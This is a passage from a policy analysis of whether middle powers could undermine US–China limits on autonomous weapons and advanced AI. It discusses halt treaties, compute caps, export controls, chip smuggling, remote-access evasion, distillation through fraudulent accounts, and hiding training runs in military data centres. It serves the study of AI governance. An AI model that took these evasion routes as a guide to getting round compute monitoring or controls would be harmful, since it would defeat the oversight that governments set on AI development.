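The alternative is a separate treaty, like the one governments negotiated on landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened its rules on mines but would not ban antipersonnel mines. That October Canada invited willing states to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and Belgium, Ireland and Mexico were early supporters. All four were among the seven states that proposed treaty talks in 2026. Negotiators in Oslo could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

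The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Israel and South Korea have not joined either, but Turkey did in 2003. At the Oslo conference, the United States asked for an exemption for the mines defending South Korea, the conference refused, and the United States did not sign. A middle power's situation thus helped keep a great power out of the treaty, but because of a military need, not exports.

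Those states stayed out, but more than 160 countries joined the treaty and together destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. About forty of the roughly fifty countries that had once made the mines stopped, including the former exporters Italy and Belgium, and open trade between governments nearly ended. The United States did not join, but it stopped exporting these mines and hardly used them for decades, which suggests that a ban can influence a state that has not signed it.

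The mine ban treaty has held up less well where members feared a neighbour that had not joined. Russia laid mines across Ukraine after 2022, and the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack, and none of them had been under pressure from an exporter.

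A ban on autonomous weapons would start from a weaker position than the ban on mines did. Many officers doubted that mines were worth the trouble, whereas armies are now spending heavily on autonomy. Mines are also easier to ban because they have no harmless setting. Inspectors can count mines in a depot, but they would have trouble telling whether a crew had run a Kargu drone in its autonomous mode.

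Such a treaty could still shrink the market, because buyers might join even if sellers did not. In September, Algeria spoke in favour of negotiations on behalf of the CCW's African parties, and African governments are among Turkey's best drone customers. If they gave up weapons that attack people without a human decision, STM would have fewer places to sell the Kargu for use in that mode, though sales of the TB2 would not be affected. The countries nearest Russia would be the hardest to keep in the treaty, because their armies must contend with jamming and their governments have just shown that they will leave a treaty they think makes them less safe.

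## Whether the argument holds for advanced AI

The United States and China have agreed on almost nothing that limits advanced AI, so there are few agreed limits for middle powers to weaken. There are still two ways to test the argument. One is to take the agreements that several writers have proposed to halt or cap AI development, and ask who could undermine them from outside. The other is to look at the existing US ban on selling its best AI chips to China, which companies in third countries have apparently evaded.

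### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have planned otherwise, so the promise required little of them, and no exporter could undermine it. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but the talks stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise both sides to send technical experts along with senior officials in future.

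The talks resumed in 2026. After a summit in Beijing in May, President Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that the summit did not cover chip export controls, although Trump said Nvidia's H200 chip had come up.

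In September the US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced another round and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites a White House statement that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one still uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not be about machines far more capable than people.

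The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Xi asked in general terms that AI always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

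The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest the two powers have come to a joint limit on autonomous weapons, but it would probably allow every weapon described here, because a crew launches each Harpy and an officer has to order a sentry gun into unattended mode. Bessent also did not define "major".

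Some middle powers went a little further. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. Neither the United States nor China signed.

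None of these undertakings caps the size of a training run, bans a kind of model or restricts a sale. MacCarthy and Schonander would similarly limit the US–China talks to a modest exchange of technical practice, excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. That may be the best way to keep the talks going, but a third country could weaken a later agreement through those three subjects.

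### Proposals for a halt

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a Californian organisation, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the cap.

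The draft would also require governments to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years at full speed to reach the cap. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore make little progress. The draft would ban research that makes training more efficient, since better methods would let people do more with fewer chips.

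Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats instead of a treaty. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They also want great powers to keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists and rogue states. Under this scheme, a middle power with a large data centre would be one more target, and probably an easier one than China. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also warns that adversaries may take a growing interest in data centres as a way to harm their rivals.

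A halt is an agreement not to build, and it can survive sales by outsiders as long as the two rivals still value each other's restraint. But if a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, as MIRI fears, it does not matter who builds it, and a single outsider that trained one would defeat the purpose of a halt. By contrast, when Turkey sells ten drones that the United States would have withheld, the other withheld drones still stay off the market. An agreement on advanced AI could therefore withstand much less leakage than one on drones, so it matters a great deal whether any outsider can train a superintelligence.

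### Who has the computing power

The largest models of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A company with 100,000 H100 chips would need about twelve days to do 10²⁶ calculations at full capacity, and several times longer in practice. The small computer in Russia's Lancet munition, which does about a trillion calculations a second, would need three million years.

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, or compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022, and 78 per cent of the new compute in the first half of 2026. China had about 10 per cent of the compute but 18 per cent of the chips, because it relies more on weaker chips. These figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. All other countries combined had somewhat less than a fifth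 of the compute. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The gap in training is even wider. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses Epoch's database of notable models to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train leading models.

These shares do not quite rule out a middle power training an advanced model. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about sixty of the world's biggest AI data centres, including some still under construction, have the capacity of 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million. A country with 1 per cent of it would have the equivalent of 440,000 H100s, roughly twice what Elon Musk's xAI had at the site where it trained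 Grok 4 in 2025. A rich middle power that put all its chips into one project could probably have matched that model. But in practice the chips belong to different companies, are spread over many sites and are busy serving customers.

No developer in the middle powers has a model that competes with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table lists the best-known middle-power developers.

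| Country | Developers | What they have built | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | General models, many of them open-weight | American chips |
| South Korea | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver | Large models, several under a government programme | American chips with Korean memory |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, MBZUAI | Falcon and K2 Think, both open-weight | American chips; a Chinese model as the base of K2 Think |
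| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Models for Arabic | American chips |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Models for businesses | American chips |
| Turkey | Various firms and institutes | Smaller models, mainly for Turkish | American chips, often foreign open-weight models |

Mistral is probably the closest to the frontier. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a small fraction of the number xAI had.

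South Korea has tried hardest to do without foreign parts. In 2025 its government picked five teams to build national models, with a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, partly because Naver's model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Turkey's drone makers also had to replace a foreign part, the Canadian camera, and succeeded. But the Korean teams still train on Nvidia chips, which no Korean company can yet replace at the scale required. The argument's first premise, that middle powers can make the restricted thing without the great powers' parts, therefore holds for drones but not for leading AI models.

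### Selling models and renting out computers

The second premise is that middle powers want to supply buyers whom the great powers would refuse. But their AI plans mostly aim at "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres that a foreign company or government cannot switch off. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that imagines Europe's future under advanced AI, argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that already owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is a reason to build at home, but it does not require a country to sell to anyone.

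However, developers can supply those buyers without wanting to. When Mistral or an Emirati institute releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it, including people in countries the United States would refuse to supply. A drone factory has to build each drone it sells, but one model release supplies every user, and nobody can recall the copies. Leakage as a share of withheld sales therefore means little for open-weight models. A better measure is how many months pass before a capability the leading companies restrict becomes free to download.

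By that measure, middle powers matter less than China, the largest supplier of open-weight models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release models that are some months behind the best American ones but ahead of anything from the middle powers. A buyer refused by Washington would have little reason to choose a French or Korean model over a Chinese one. If China joined an agreement to halt AI development, middle-power developers would matter more, because theirs would be the newest models still being released.

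The closest counterpart to Turkey's drone trade is the rental of computing power. Chinese companies cannot buy America's best chips, but they have been able to rent time on them in data centres in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, served Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia and is suspected of also diverting chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is more than five times Turkey's drone exports in 2025, though the deals may have been spread over several years.

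This looks like a strong case for the third premise, that outside suppliers sell enough to make restraint costly. Singapore and Malaysia, where some of the data centres are, do not make advanced weapons on the scale of Turkey or Israel, but they can still rent out computers. Washington can cut off these suppliers, however, because all their equipment comes from an American company.

### Washington's hold on chips

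On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to do that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at full capacity for a year, that many chips could do about as many calculations as it took to train GPT-4.

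Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Commerce sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Sales to American companies in those five countries are exempt.

The rule is unusually broad. It covers a foreign-made server that contains an American chip, however small the chip's share of the server's value, and it continues to apply to later owners. Israel could say that its Harpy contained no American parts, but nearly every country's data centres contain American chips. Almost all of the world's AI compute also comes through a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

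Dependence on American technology has given Washington leverage before. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei and sell its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The fourth premise rules out this kind of bargain between great powers and outside suppliers.

The hold may be weaker than it looks. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the rule came more than two years later. Tang reported that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps on to another country. Malaysia says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Chips that have already arrived keep working, much as China kept its Harpys after Israel gave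 way.

The United States also wants to sell its AI technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), pairs the new controls with a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 AI chips, and Washington has approved large sales to the Gulf. The November rule also formally rescinded most of a Biden-era system of worldwide licences, including its control on exporting the trained parameters of certain models. A government that intended to enforce a halt would probably have kept the licences and the control on parameters.

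The fifth premise is that a great power facing outside supply loosens its limits. In this case Washington tightened them. The best counterexample is Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Its supporters argued that refusing to sell only handed the market to Huawei. This is the leakage argument, but the outside supplier is the buyer's own industry, not a middle power. Bessent says that China has since ordered few H200s, as it tries to build its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei could therefore have replaced only a small part of what Nvidia was not selling, so leakage alone was a weak reason to loosen the limits.

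### How outsiders could catch up

Four things make the gap between the leaders and everyone else smaller than the compute shares suggest.

Newcomers can build on open-weight models. The Emirati K2 Think, for example, began as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so its developers avoided most of the cost of training.

Developers can also copy a stronger model by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A middle-power developer could do the same for less than it would cost to produce equivalent training data.

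Training also takes less compute over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, in two years MIRI's fixed cap would allow models that would take about eight times as much compute to train today, unless the ban on research into better methods worked.

Finally, CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle figure is tiny compared with the American stock, but it is more than the 100,000 chips xAI had when it opened its first large data centre that year.

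Suppose the leading companies stop after training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and a middle power outside the agreement can use only 10²⁵, a fiftieth as many. If training becomes three times as efficient every year and the country gets no new chips, it catches up in about three and a half years. If its compute also grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, which Stanford HAI estimates has been the worldwide rate since 2022, it catches up in less than two years.

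The example probably makes catching up look too easy. The leading companies do much of the research that makes training cheaper, so costs would fall more slowly if they stopped. Distillation and open-weight models can take a follower close to the best existing model, but they offer little help in passing it, because there is no better model to copy. To go beyond the point where the leaders stopped, an outsider would need its own research, a great many chips, and a reason to try. A country that fears superintelligence enough to support a halt has no such reason, and a less fearful one may still prefer American protection to winning a race against the two great powers.

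This makes chips the most important part of an agreement. If the supply of new chips were controlled, a middle power would take years to become a threat to a halt, and the United States and China could detect the threat as it developed. Without that control, it might take only a year or two. The missile regime also worked best when outsiders relied on a few suppliers who were willing to restrict their exports.

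### Middle powers that hold the bottlenecks

Some of those few suppliers are based in middle powers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography depends on.

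South Korea's position gives it influence over China in particular. Epoch AI expects that, without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, propose that middle powers agree not to build superintelligence and restrict trade with any state that tries. As more countries joined, a great power would lose more by staying out, until joining was the better choice. Middle powers would then be imposing restraint on the great powers, whereas in the argument about exports they undermine it.

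The plan has the advantage of involving few suppliers. Dozens of countries can make drones, but the Dutch, South Korean and Japanese governments could together stop most new production of advanced chips. A cartel of three governments is much easier to organise than one of drone exporters.

Still, the objections are serious. One is that these states do not fully control their own bottlenecks. ASML's machines use light sources made in San Diego, and since December 2024 Washington has claimed the right to block sales of Korean memory to China because it is made with American technology. The Netherlands restricted sales of advanced machines to China largely because Washington asked. Tang reports that some US Senate bills would compel the Dutch and the Japanese to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. Both countries would find it much harder to withhold the same machines from the United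 States.

Cutting off chip supplies would also be costly for South Korea, where semiconductors made up about a quarter of exports in 2025. The country relies on American troops to deter North Korea, and it would not sign a weapons treaty without the major powers. It is hard to imagine it cutting off Nvidia's memory supply to stop an American company from training a model, even if its government thought the model was dangerous.

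A cut-off would also work slowly. Withholding lithography machines reduces the number of chips made a few years later. Withholding memory would have an effect sooner, since makers need it for every new AI chip. Neither step would affect the tens of millions of chips already in data centres, so under MIRI's draft, governments would monitor those chips, which a coalition of suppliers could not do alone.

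Buyers have also replaced suppliers that cut them off. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Korean companies found other suppliers or made more at home, and their imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell sharply. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after Seoul announced that a South Korean foundation, instead of the Japanese companies, would compensate the victims. That concession came more than three years after the controls, from a new government that wanted better relations with Japan, so the controls probably did little to bring it about. Replacing ASML's machines would take much longer than replacing a chemical, and China has already been trying for years. Even so, once a threat has worked, the target has a strong reason to end its dependence on the supplier.

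The states that control bottlenecks may not want a halt anyway. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would build AI infrastructure together and pull ahead. That would increase orders for Dutch, Korean and Japanese companies, while a coalition for restraint would reduce them. Most governments would find the coalition to build much easier to explain to voters.

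The bottleneck states are more likely to help enforce an agreement that Washington and Beijing already want. ASML has records of where its machines are, and memory makers have records of who buys their products. These would help inspectors estimate how many AI chips exist, and both great powers might trust figures from The Hague or Seoul more than each other's.

### Whether weapons exports could matter indirectly

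Middle powers' autonomous weapons might make an agreement on advanced AI harder to reach, even if these countries cannot break one by exporting models. Military demand is the obvious connection between autonomous weapons and advanced AI.

The simplest version of this idea does not work, because autonomous weapons create little demand for the largest models. Developers can train software that recognises vehicles with far less compute than MIRI's cap allows, so Turkey could keep improving its armed drones under a complete halt on superintelligence.

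Leading models do have military uses, especially in intelligence, planning and cyberattacks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expects Chinese models to do the same soon. A government that sees such models as weapons will be reluctant to stop improving them. But this demand comes from what the great powers' own companies have built, so Washington would want these models even if Baykar had never sold a drone.

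Weapons exports could more plausibly affect advanced AI through fear. In the race models, competitors take less care the more they hate losing to each other, and a war in which both sides use imported autonomous weapons could make rivals more hostile. Iran's drones made Russia and the West somewhat more hostile to each other. There is little sign of a similar effect between the United States and China, whose leaders agreed to talk about AI in the same year that the United States used its copy of the Iranian drone in combat.

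Autonomous weapons may do the most damage to an agreement by making inspection harder. A halt depends on knowing where the chips are, and armed forces do not want foreigners inspecting their data centres. South Korea is opening five defence AI centres, and other middle powers will probably follow as their drones and sentry systems come to rely on software that needs constant retraining. Each government could ask for a military exemption, and a large enough military data centre could hide a forbidden training run. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary server cabinets, so inspectors would have to check even small army sites. A drone maker that sold its customers the computers to retrain the software would add more such sites in more countries, although each would probably be far too small to train a leading model.
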